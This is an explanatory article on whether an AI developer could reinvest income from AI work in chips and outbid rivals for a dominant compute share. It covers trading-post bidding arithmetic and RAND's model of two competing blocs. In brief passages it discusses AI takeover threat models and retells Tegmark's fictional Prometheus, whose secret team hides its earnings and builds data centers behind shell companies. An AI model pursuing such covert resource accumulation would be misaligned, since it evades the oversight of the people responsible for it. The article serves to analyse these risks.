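# Reinvesting revenue from AI labor in hardware to outbid rivals

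## How income from AI work could buy a lead in hardware

Companies that develop artificial intelligence run their systems on specialised computer chips, mostly in large data centers. *Compute* means this hardware and the use of it, whether owned or rented. The amount of compute a developer has limits how many copies of an AI system it can run at once and how large a system it can train. For years developers paid for most of their compute with *outside finance*, meaning money from investors or lenders, but revenue from customers now covers a growing share. This could create a *reinvestment loop*, in which AI systems do paid work, the developer spends the income on compute, and the added compute lets the systems do more paid work.

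Many businesses grow by reinvesting their profits, but AI developers are unusual because their product is also their workforce. A law firm that wants to double its output has to find and train as many lawyers as it already has, while an AI developer can copy its software onto twice as many chips. The open question is whether one developer could get ahead early, keep reinvesting, and gain an ever larger *compute share*, the fraction of the world's AI compute that it owns or rents.

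### The steps of the loop

The loop starts with paid work, which developers in 2026 sell in several forms. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to use an AI assistant. Businesses connect their own software to the developer's model and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. Developers sell coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, in both ways. Other systems answer customer-service questions for shops and banks, often for a fee per conversation. A person usually still decides what to ask for and checks the result, and the fee is usually far below the wage for the hours saved.

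If AI could do most jobs, developers would be selling into a much larger market, the world's wage bill. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher on the economics of advanced AI, estimated in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, that wages were $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year in a world economy of about $100 trillion.

Companies often report revenue as a *run rate*, the latest month's or quarter's figure scaled up to a full year. Much of that money has to cover salaries, electricity and the compute that served the customers. A stricter measure is *free cash flow*, the cash a company earns from its operations minus what it spends on equipment and buildings. A developer with negative free cash flow still depends on outside finance or savings, even if its revenue is growing fast.

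The developer uses what remains, plus any money from investors, to buy or rent chips. Buying them counts as *capital expenditure*, which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Renting often means signing a long contract with a data-center owner, which may include a *non-cancellable commitment*, a promise to pay for future compute whether or not the developer uses it. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 AI processors that would do the same amount of computing. The *lead time* is the delay between ordering the hardware and having it installed and running.

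Once its chips are running, the developer has to divide them between serving customers with today's model and training a better one. Running more copies of today's model brings in cash now, while training brings in nothing for a while but may produce a model that can do work the old one could not. In Patel's illustration, a model costs $100 million to train and earns $500 million, which leaves $400 million to train the next model, and that one earns $4 billion. The illustration leaves out the cost of serving customers and assumes that customers will buy far more work from each new model than from the last.

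A developer can get some of the gain without buying more hardware. Shulman pointed out that better software can run at once on every chip a developer already has, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. He therefore expected any acceleration to start with software, with hardware following.

### Early versions of the idea

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a fictional story about reinvesting income from AI work in computing power. The story also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus and sets it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks such as transcribing audio. The team rents computers from Amazon's cloud division and earns more than $2 for every $1 of rent. Customers pay after about eight hours, and the team spends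 the income on renting more computers, so its money doubles three times a day.

In Tegmark's story, the team soon runs short of chores and finds that it cannot earn more than about $1 million a day from them without drawing attention. It moves on to animated series, which bring in $10 million a day within a month of launch and over $100 million a day after three months. It then hires engineers to build its own data centers behind shell companies. Tegmark conveniently assumes that Amazon never raises the rent on its computers and that no competitor has a comparable AI. The shortage of chores is more realistic, since any seller who keeps doubling output eventually runs out of buyers at the old price.

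In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, the host Katja Grace (2014) asked why people expect intelligence to grow abruptly when money, which can also be invested to get more of it, grows steadily. One participant answered that an AI improving its own design is a new field of investment, and that the steady growth of the modern economy would look explosive to someone from a premodern one.

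The group also discussed a small team with a budget of $1 billion, which would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, or more than thirteen doublings, to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented that even this gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output.

### What a chip could earn

Shulman estimated how much money a single chip could earn. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview, he started from the H100, which cost about $30,000. By his estimate it performs about as many operations per second as a human brain, though with less memory. If software could make it do the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, the chip would earn back its price in 300 hours, or under two weeks of continuous running. Over a full year it would earn nearly $900,000.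 In the 2023 interview he had imagined a later chip that matched the best software engineers and worked four times their hours, and he put its earnings near $10 million a year.

With returns like these, AI buyers would outbid other customers for chip production. Shulman thought manufacturers could raise their output of AI chips more than tenfold by redirecting existing factories, because in 2023 AI chips took up only a small part of the leading factories' capacity. To go further, they would need new factories, which take years to build. But a buyer who expects a chip to pay for itself in weeks could pay ten times as much to speed up construction.

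Shulman acknowledged that chips would cost more during such a rush. Manufacturers normally recover the cost of their machines over several years. The largest manufacturer owned plant and equipment worth more than a year of its sales, so it would have to raise prices steeply to pay for a second set out of a single year's revenue. Shulman argued that the gap between $30,000 and what the chip could earn left plenty of room for such increases.

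This strategy depends on the price of AI work holding up as more chips do it, and computing has a poor record on this. Shulman estimated that each doubling of the world's compute had historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15 percent. Computers did a narrow set of tasks, mainly arithmetic, and additional arithmetic became less valuable as the rest of the economy failed to keep up. If AI work followed the same pattern, a developer that doubled its chips would earn about 15 percent more, far too little to pay for the next doubling, and the cycle of reinvestment would die out.

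Shulman expects the response to rise to a full doubling or more as AI takes on a larger share of tasks. He reasons by analogy with population, since a country with twice as many workers produces about twice as much once it has built the tools for them, because the extra people can do every kind of job. The analogy applies to AI that can replace people broadly. Products that do only some of the tasks in a job would fall somewhere in between.

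The industry-wide figure is probably too pessimistic for a small developer. A firm with 1 percent of the market can double its sales by taking customers from others, with little effect on the price of AI work, but a firm with half the market cannot. The reinvestment loop should therefore be strongest while a developer is small and weaken as its share grows, which is a reason to doubt that it would end in dominance.

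Shulman expected concentration to come from developers pooling their compute as well as from reinvestment, because a research effort with twice the compute goes twice as fast, which is worth more than two separate efforts. He pictured the leader as a very large company or a consortium, probably under government supervision and possibly with government money. He also said the process could stall if enormous spending failed to produce AI that could do skilled research. Further growth would then have to wait for the ordinary growth of the economy, since the world can shift its resources into AI only once.

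### Would the leader already need a large part of world spending?

The sharpest objection to the idea that one project could buy its way far ahead of its rivals came out of a 2019 debate about secrecy. The debate began with a post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He assumed that AI would change the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Even so, he saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world. In his scenario, every project can use published discoveries, but the leading project can also use the ones it has kept secret, so its lead widens. Investors, a parent company or a government fund it for perhaps five years while this happens.

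Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had taken as his premise, replied in the comments that a project that hoarded its AI would fall behind. A project needs hardware and other people's technology, and companies that sell their AI can reinvest the revenue in both. He argued that a project productive enough to take over the world by hoarding could also have done so by selling its products.

Kokotajlo then asked whether, if compute was what mattered, one project would have more of it than the others and pull ahead for as long as its funds lasted. Christiano answered that in such a world computers would already account for a large fraction of all spending. A project with more compute than all the others combined would therefore account for a large fraction of the world's spending, and he would call a project that size a coalition of states. Kokotajlo said he had meant more compute than any single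 rival. His example was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which he believed had the largest compute budget of any AI project at the time and still spent a tiny fraction of the world's total.

They were partly misunderstanding each other, but they also disagree. If bigger projects get so much more out of each chip that being somewhat ahead of second place is enough, a lead can be fairly cheap. Christiano allowed for this and said it would imply a gigantic market failure, which people should then try to explain. He allowed one other exception, in which sellers price compute far too low.

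Shulman's example is a $30,000 chip that sells for about a thirtieth of what it could earn in a year. A developer who noticed this before sellers and rivals did could buy a large share of compute with a small part of the world's money. The main question is how long chips would stay this underpriced, and the exchange did not settle it. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the original post's key arguments was "importantly flawed".

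### Why it matters, and what could stop it

The question matters to people who fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people directing them, gain control over everyone else. Most takeover stories include a step that somebody might notice and stop, such as a break-in or a coup. A developer that buys chips at the asking price uses no force, ordinarily breaks no law, and looks like a normal growing business. Most of the scenarios that worry Shulman pass through a stage in which AI does the research that improves AI, probably on a large fraction of the world's compute, and lawful purchases could supply that compute. The developer might find it harder to keep the compute than to buy it. In the 2014 discussion that Grace hosted, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's without serious repercussions.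 Kokotajlo agreed on this point. He doubted that selling products could ever be enough to take over the world, because a firm that successful would sooner or later face nationalisation, taxes or imitators.

Five factors affect how large a lead one developer can gain by reinvesting its income in hardware. When a developer bids for a limited supply of chips, it raises their price, so each dollar of income buys less compute. Rivals also bid, above all the *cloud giants* (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), which build the largest data centers and have large incomes from other businesses. Outside finance lets a developer buy ahead of its income, but it also lets a competitor with little income keep up. Lead times slow reinvestment, because a chip that could repay its price in two weeks earns nothing during the months it waits for a building and a power connection. Finally, contracts, company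 charters and laws can restrict how much compute a developer may buy, or from whom.

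## A worked example of bidding for a fixed supply of chips

A small market with made-up numbers shows how much compute share a developer can get for its money. Suppose the world's factories can make at most 100 identical chips a year. One developer, the leader, spends 30 units of money on chips (say, billions of dollars), and its rivals together spend 70. The price settles at 1 unit per chip, where total spending just covers all 100 chips, so the leader gets 30 chips.

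Now the leader doubles its spending to 60 while its rivals go on spending 70. Total spending on the same 100 chips rises to 130, so the price rises to 1.3 and the leader gets 46 chips, 1.54 times as many as before for twice the money. The rivals get 54 chips instead of 70, although their spending has not changed, and the chip makers collect the extra 30. If the rivals then double their spending too, the price rises to 2 and the leader is back at 30 chips but now pays 60 for them.

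### The share rule

In each case a buyer's share of the new chips equals its spending divided by total spending on them. Economists call a market with this rule a *trading post*, an idea Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced to explain how prices form. *Universal Growth in Production Economies* (Brânzei, Mehta and Nisan, 2018) gives an example in which two buyers bid $0.20 and $0.30 for the same good and get 40 percent and 60 percent of it.

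They also worked out what happens when producers keep reinvesting under this rule. In their model, each producer makes one good from other producers' goods and bids in every round with the money from its last sales. The economy grows if it can, and the gap between the producers in the most productive chain of trades and everyone else widens without limit. The gap among producers inside that chain stays bounded. The analogy to AI developers is loose, because they bid for the same good and mostly do not trade with each other, but something similar holds for chips. If every developer earns the same on each chip and reinvests all of it, their spending grows in step and their shares stay the same. To pull ahead on income alone, a developer has to earn more per chip than its rivals.

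To get a share *s* of the new chips, the leader has to spend *s*/(1 − *s*) times what its rivals spend, so large shares are very expensive. If rivals spend 70, half the chips would cost the leader 70 and three quarters would cost 210. Ninety percent would cost 630 and raise the price to 7. The leader would then be spending 21 times its original amount to get three times the chips.

The average price understates what the leader pays for one more chip, because its own bidding raises the price of every chip it buys. One more chip costs it the market price divided by the rivals' share of the chips, which is 1.43 when the leader has 30 percent and 70 when it has 90 percent. If a chip is worth 2 to the leader over its lifetime, it should stop at a share of about 41 percent. Shulman's estimate for the H100 implies a value of about 30, in which case the leader should continue to about 85 percent,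 spending roughly 390. But that assumes rivals would keep spending 70 while chips sold for less than 5 and earned 30, and rivals who could earn close to that much would raise their bids too.

Chip makers do not always sell to whoever pays most. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, Patel asked Nvidia's chief executive why the company does not sell to the highest bidder. Huang replied that doing so is bad business. He said Nvidia quotes a price, keeps to it when demand rises, and serves customers first come, first served, though it may skip a buyer whose data center is not ready. Suppose the price in the example stays at 1 while the leader orders 60 chips and its rivals order 70. The leader gets all 60 if it orders first and only 30 if it orders last. Ordering early and having a data center ready then matter more than bidding high. Rents for chips that are already running do respond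 to demand, as the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2026, so the share rule fits the rental market better than it fits Nvidia's sales.

### When factories can make more chips

Now suppose that chip output grows in proportion to price instead of staying fixed, so that a 10 percent higher price brings 10 percent more chips. The leader again doubles its spending to 60, and total spending is again 130. Price and output each rise by about 14 percent, since 1.14 times 1.14 is about 1.3, and the leader gets about 53 chips instead of 46.

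| Case | Leader spends | Rivals spend | Chips made | Price | Leader's chips | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1.00 | 30 | 30% |
| Leader doubles | 60 | 70 | 100 | 1.30 | 46 | 46% |
| Everyone doubles | 60 | 140 | 100 | 2.00 | 30 | 30% |
| Leader takes 90% | 630 | 70 | 100 | 7.00 | 90 | 90% |
| Leader doubles, output grows with price | 60 | 70 | 114 | 1.14 | 53 | 46% |

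The leader's share is 46 percent whether or not output grows, because all buyers still pay the same price. The extra chips are split among all buyers, so the rivals get 61 instead of 54. A more flexible chip industry would therefore let the leader's AI workforce grow faster without giving it a larger share of the world's compute.

The more realistic version depends on the time period. Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in the chip supply lasts more than two or three years once manufacturers see the demand, though he expected energy to take longer. If he is right, it is reasonable to treat the supply as fixed over one year but not over five.

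### New chips and installed chips

The share rule covers only the chips sold in a given year, but a developer's power depends on all the chips it has running. Suppose the world already has 300 chips, the leader owns 90 of them, and none wear out. If the leader buys 46 of the 100 new chips this year, it will have 136 out of 400, or 34 percent. If it keeps buying 46 percent of the new chips every year, its share of all chips will reach 40 percent after the fifth year and can never pass 46 percent.

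Fast growth in production shortens this lag. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that the amount of compute the industry builds each year was roughly tripling. If production had always tripled every year, the latest year's chips would make up two thirds of all the chips ever made. A leader that went from 30 to 46 percent of new chips would then have about 41 percent of the total within a year. At the same growth rate, if a developer stopped buying chips for two years, its share of the total would fall to a ninth of what it had been.

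### Delay

The example has also treated chips as if they started work on the day the leader paid for them. To see what the lead time does, let *a* be the income that a developer reinvests each year, as a multiple of the value of its installed hardware, and let *L* be the lead time in years. Hardware that starts running today was bought with the income of *L* years ago, when the developer had fewer chips. If its hardware grows at a steady continuous rate *g*, it was then smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*), and so was its income. New hardware therefore arrives at a rate of *a*·e^(−*gL*) times the current stock. That rate is the growth rate itself:

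*g* = *a*·e^(−*gL*)

Suppose the hardware earns back its value every year after running costs and the developer reinvests all of it, so *a* = 1. With no lead time, *g* is 1, which compounds to growth of 172 percent a year. Growth falls to 76 percent with a lead time of one year and 53 percent with two. Higher chip prices also slow growth, because each chip's income buys less hardware. If the price rises by 30 percent, as it did when the leader doubled its spending, *a* falls from 1 to 0.77, and growth with a one-year lead time falls from 76 to 61 percent.

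The same equation appears in economic models of factories that take time to build. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) uses it to find the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when investment pays off only after a fixed lag, and traces this treatment of delay to Michał Kalecki in 1935. It also cites data on American companies, which took about two years on average to install a new facility.

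Delay matters most when returns are very high. If each chip earned thirty times its price in a year and there were no lead time, a developer could multiply its hardware more than a trillionfold in a year, which is absurd. With a lead time of one year, the hardware grows about twelvefold a year, and with two years, about four and a half times. That is still very fast, but the lead time is now the main limit on growth, and halving it would help the developer more than doubling what each chip earns.

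*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, treats delay as less important. It assumes that investment adjusts gradually toward its intended level, instead of arriving all at once after a wait. If the adjustment takes about as long as capital needs to earn back its cost, growth falls to about 62 percent of its rate without delay. Erdil and Besiroglu judged this reduction small enough to ignore beside their other uncertainties. In the example with *a* = 1 and a delay of one year, their method gives growth of 86 percent a year, close to the 76 percent above. At *a* = 30, it gives nearly 150-fold growth a year, compared with twelvefold under the fixed wait. The results differ because some of the money in their version becomes working hardware almost immediately. The fixed wait is probably closer to the truth for AI chips, because a data center earns nothing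 until it has power and cooling, though a developer that can rent chips already in operation avoids most of the wait.

A long lead time also forces the developer to order hardware before it knows what customers will want. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute, given how much income Amodei expected from AI. Amodei replied that a developer that bought enough for a boom in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the boom came a year late.

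### What a chip earns

The calculations above take *a* as given, but it depends on how much useful work a chip does, what customers pay for that work, and the cost of running the chip.

The research group Epoch AI has argued that doubling a developer's chips can more than double its output. The developer can run twice as many copies of its model, and it can also spend twice as much compute on training, which gives it a model that does more with each hour of running. Epoch AI writes output as proportional to *I*·*T*^*c*, where *I* is the compute that runs the model, *T* is the compute that trained it, and *c* is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If *c* is 1, doubling both gives four times the output. If the leader in the example gets 1.54 times the compute for both purposes, its output rises to 2.37 times its earlier level. On this view, the leader's output can grow more than its spending,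 which doubled, even after it bids up the price of chips. Epoch AI sets aside the effect of extra output on prices, and expects the tradeoff between training and running to hold over only a limited range.

Better models also raise what older chips can earn. In Patel's interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis explained why an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier, which is unusual for computer hardware.

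More output brings in more income only if customers buy it without a large price cut. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated from sales data that a 1 percent price cut raises use of AI models by just over 1 percent in the short run. If the increase were, for illustration, 1.1 percent across the whole market, sellers who doubled their output would have to cut the price by 47 percent to sell it all, and their revenue would rise by only about 7 percent. This is less than the 15 percent that Shulman took from the history of computing, though the estimate is preliminary and customers find more uses for cheap AI over time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, like Shulman, expects a better response in the long run, since total output would rise in proportion to compute once AI could do all the work that growth depends on.

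### Would competition remove the leader's margin?

Even if AI work becomes enormously valuable, its sellers might not make much money from it. Farmers often earn little from growing food everyone needs, because buyers can get the same grain from somebody else. *Unit economics vs the singularity*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to AI. Customers can easily switch models, so a developer has to offer either the cheapest model or the best. Staying best is hard because rivals can train cheaper models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Once distilled models are about as good as the originals, competition pushes prices down to the cost of the compute that runs them.

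Companies that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, might face the worst form of this problem. They buy similar chips and train on similar data. If their AI systems also do the research, each system should find most of the same improvements, and the products should grow more alike. Buyers would then choose on price, and no developer would make much profit from AGI, however much its customers gained. This would nearly stop the reinvestment loop, because a developer that charged only its running costs, including the cost of chips, could replace its hardware but would have no money left to outbid rivals. The gains would go to customers and to sellers of the scarce input, who for now are the chip makers.

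Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that competition began to drive the decline in May 2024, and points to a price war started by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to OpenAI's release of the cheap GPT-4o mini. Falling prices don't show that margins have vanished, because the cost of running a model has been falling too. Demirer and colleagues also found that openly available models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of equal measured ability. Some buyers still pay for the closed models, so they must not see the two as identical.

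*Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) shows how a margin can survive price competition. In the market it proposes, AI providers bid for each customer's requests, and the cheapest provider that meets the required quality wins. The winner is paid the cost of the next-cheapest qualifying provider, so its margin is the difference between that cost and its own. In the paper's tests, that margin ran from 10 to 71 percent, depending on the task and the quality required. A leader could keep a large margin on a job that only its model can do well enough, but almost none on work that ten other models can do.

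Amodei gave Patel a different reason to expect profits. Building leading AI models costs so much that only three or four companies will do it, as in cloud computing, and their models are good at different things. With so few sellers, Amodei expects a *Cournot equilibrium*, in which each firm decides how much to sell knowing that extra sales lower the price. In the textbook version, a firm's margin as a fraction of its price equals its market share divided by the percentage rise in demand from a 1 percent price cut. With the 1.1 percent rise used above, three equal firms would each keep about 30 percent and ten equal firms about 9 percent. But these margins exist because each firm holds back some output, and a developer that puts all its income into chips and sells everything they produce does not.

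Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternatives are, so one that stopped training new models would be profitable for about two months. Amodei had used round numbers to describe the cost of keeping up. A model costs $1 billion to train, and the next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. But the company loses money overall because it is also spending $10 billion to train the next model. Amodei expects this to ease when training budgets stop growing so fast. Until then, much of the income from a good model goes into staying ahead. If every developer does the same, their spending rises together, and under the share rule each gets the same share of the chips as before.

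Amodei also said that AI able to build AI could spread that ability throughout the economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage, though he placed this well after the arrival of very powerful systems. The leader would then have to spend its margin on hardware before its rivals caught up. If its lead lasted six months and chips took a year from order to operation, its new chips would start running after the rivals had caught up and would earn no more than the rivals' chips.

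## RAND's model of two competitors that reinvest their income

A leader keeps its lead only if it gains ground faster than its rivals can copy it. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, models this contest with a set of equations in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). In the model, two economies, a leader and a follower, both use AI to do work that people once did and spend part of their income on hardware. Sytsma calls them blocs because each could be a country or a group of allies.

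The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when economic feedback keeps widening its lead and the follower could not realistically restore the balance in time. The term echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it covers income, not military power or what the leader would do with its wealth. It depends on whether the lead is growing rather than on its size, so a leader that is 10 percent richer can have a decisive advantage while one that is five times richer can lack it.

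### The three gaps

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, *x*, measures how good their AI is. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much work AI does in each economy. The hardware gap, *h*, measures how much capacity each has to run AI, including chips, data centers and power. Each of these, like the income gap, *y*, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

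The gaps change at these yearly rates:

- technology: λx·*x* + β·(the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- deployment: ρ·*x* + λz·*z* − τ·(*z* − *h*), where the last term applies only if *z* is larger than *h*
- hardware: μ·*y* + λh·*h*

| Parameter | What it does | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λx | Shrinks the technology gap if negative, as the follower copies; widens it if positive, as better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
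| β | Turns a lead in running AI into better technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Turns better technology into wider use | 0 to 1 |
| λz | Shrinks the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | Holds deployment back when hardware is short | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Turns higher income into faster growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | Shrinks the hardware gap as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |

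A λx of −0.14, for example, would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. Each equation also has a head-start term, which widens the gap for the first 3 to 24 months and then fades. At its strongest, a 24-month head start gives the leader about a sevenfold lead on one dimension.

### Two settings for capital and two for hardware

In Sytsma's model, income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories and machines. If capital adjusts fast, investment follows productivity at once, and the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. A leader whose AI makes it four times as productive as the follower then has four times the follower's income. If capital adjusts slowly, the same leader starts with only about 2.6 times the follower's income, because capital accounts for 30 percent of output and has not yet caught up.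 With Sytsma's depreciation rates, capital takes 8 to 14 years to close half of the remaining distance.

When hardware is plentiful, each bloc runs as much AI as it wants, and a lead can reinforce itself through use alone, because wider use improves the technology and better technology spreads further. This happens when βρ > λx·λz, meaning the two reinforcing effects outweigh the two kinds of decay. When hardware is scarce, how much AI a bloc runs depends on its hardware, so *h* replaces *z* in both learning and income.

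A run can move from one setting to another. For example, a leader may start with spare hardware, expand its use of AI until it has no spare hardware left, and then grow only as fast as it can add more.

### When reinvestment alone widens the lead

With scarce hardware and fast capital, Sytsma finds that the lead widens by reinvestment when

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This can happen even if the follower is steadily copying the leader's technology, which makes λx negative. The product on the right is positive because both of its factors are negative.

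To see where the condition comes from, suppose λx = −0.15, λh = −0.2 and μ = 0.05. Each unit of hardware gap shrinks by 0.2 a year as the follower builds. The leader's extra hardware also brings in extra income, and spending some of it on hardware adds back 0.05, so the net loss is 0.15. Each unit of hardware gap widens the technology gap by β a year, while copying narrows the technology gap at a rate of 0.15 a year. These effects balance when the technology gap is β/0.15 times the hardware gap. A technology gap of that size raises the leader's income enough to add 0.05 × β/0.15, or β/3, a year for each unit of hardware gap. The lead widens if β/3 is more than 0.15, so β has to exceed 0.45.

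That requirement is demanding, because a leader with twice the follower's hardware would have to improve its technology about 37 percent a year faster than the follower just from running more AI, before copying narrows the gap. Nobody has measured β for advanced AI, and Sytsma let it range from 0 to 1 because there was no precedent. The threshold also depends heavily on μ. It falls to 0.15 at μ = 0.1 and rises to 2.85, far outside Sytsma's range, at μ = 0.01.

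Crossing the threshold doesn't bring quick dominance either. If β is 0.6 in this example, a leader that starts with 1.5 times the follower's income would have about 1.9 times as much after 20 years. Even if β is 1, it would have just under six times as much. Slow capital doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the gap take even longer to widen.

### What the simulations found

Because many parameters are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years, drawing each parameter at random from its range. The runs covered both speeds of capital and head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Sytsma counted how many ended with the leader's income at least a hundred times the follower's. At that point, a leader could spend ten times the follower's entire annual income on hardware by using a tenth of its own.

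The blocs converged in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, and a longer head start hardly changed that share. It mainly gave the leader a larger initial advantage in the runs that diverged. The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap ranged from 39 percent, with a 3-month head start and slow capital, to 62 percent, with a 24-month head start and fast capital. In the many runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader ended only about 1.3 times as rich as the other bloc on average.

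Of the 2,024 extreme runs, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a λx above zero. In 80, the gap came from reinvestment in hardware, and in 2 it came from deployment alone. Deployment alone rarely caused the gap, although random draws from these ranges meet its condition more than four times out of five even when λx is negative. A leader that expands its use of AI fast enough to meet this condition soon runs short of hardware, and then its growth depends on how fast it can buy more.

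In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short essay with the same title as the report, Sytsma writes that the median run with self-reinforcing technology took about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, and a few runs took only three. Without such technology, the median was about 14.5 years.

### Stopping the leader late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One policy, *full-stack denial*, combines limits on advanced chips, such as export controls, with measures that slow the leader's research and hardware construction. The medium version cuts β and μ by a fifth, increases the effect of hardware shortages, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02.

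Medium-strength denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 6 percent of the extreme runs with self-reinforcing technology and 68 percent of those without it. Strong denial prevented it in 12 percent and 93 percent, respectively. At medium strength, a milder policy that tries to keep the leader's AI from spreading to other countries prevented it in under 1 percent and 15 percent.

Denial works on the hardware loop. In the example with β = 0.6, medium denial lowers β to 0.48 and raises the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.86, so the lead starts to shrink. Medium denial does little against self-reinforcing technology, because it subtracts only 0.04 from a λx of 0.3 and the lead keeps compounding almost as fast.

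The higher success rates come from only about 80 runs. They also include every run that stayed below a hundredfold gap until year 20, even those that were only late in reaching it. After medium denial, 60 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology ended below a fiftyfold gap, which better measures how many runs the policy really changed.

Strong denial stopped about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs if it began early, about twice the success rate of denial that began at a fivefold gap. To start early, a government would have to act before it could be sure which kind of lead it was facing.

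### How much the range for λx decides

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology was self-reinforcing in about 62 percent of draws by assumption. Every one of those runs diverges, whatever the other parameters are. The published counts therefore imply a sharp split:

| | λx above zero | λx below zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs expected from the range | about 2,500 | about 1,500 |
| Runs in which the lead keeps widening | all | about 660 |
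| Runs that reach a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share that reach a hundredfold gap | about 78% | about 5% |

About 51 percent of all runs are extreme, mostly because of the 62 percent chance of self-reinforcing technology. Lowering that chance to 10 percent and keeping everything else the same would give about 13 percent. Sytsma says the results are not forecasts and the ranges are deliberately wide, but a reader who remembers only "40 to 60 percent" will draw a much stronger conclusion than the model supports.

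The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated how much faster AI software would improve if AI did all the research. Sytsma took a fourfold speedup, assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after rivals copy it, and got 0.53 a year. That figure is a steady gain, which widens the gap by the same factor each year, but the model uses it as a rate of compounding, so the yearly gain itself grows with the gap. Starting from a 10 percent lead, a steady gain of 0.53 makes the leader's technology about 220 times better than its rival's after ten years, while a λx of 0.50 makes it about 1.4 million times better. Values near the top of the range therefore imply a much faster-growing lead than the 0.53 estimate does.

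*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a later paper by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are for a burst of progress once AI can do all AI research. Sytsma's similar figure of 62 percent is for a λx above zero, which requires the leader to keep pulling away for 20 years from a follower that is copying it.

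Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI. They think the engineers' estimate is probably too high. On those numbers, a better model doesn't yet speed up research enough for a technology gap to widen by itself, even without copying. They also found that the effect has been growing, so λx could turn positive later.

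λx combines two forces that work against each other, and it helps to look at them separately. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, copying closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month, while each side's own research speeds up as its AI improves. If copying closed 3 percent of the gap a month, the leader's research would have to widen the gap by more than about 37 percent a year before λx rose above zero.

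Diminishing returns could also shrink a richer leader's advantage. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a model trained on a fixed budget of $1,000 with one whose budget starts at the same level and grows about 3.6-fold a year. The richer developer's lead in accuracy widens and then narrows, because each increase in spending improves accuracy less, while better chips and software help both. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points to another use for the money, since models also do better when they use more compute to reason through a problem. In Sytsma's equations, doubling the hardware ratio always adds the same amount to the leader's technological progress. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, runaway leads would become very large but limited.

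### Why the hardware loop looks rare

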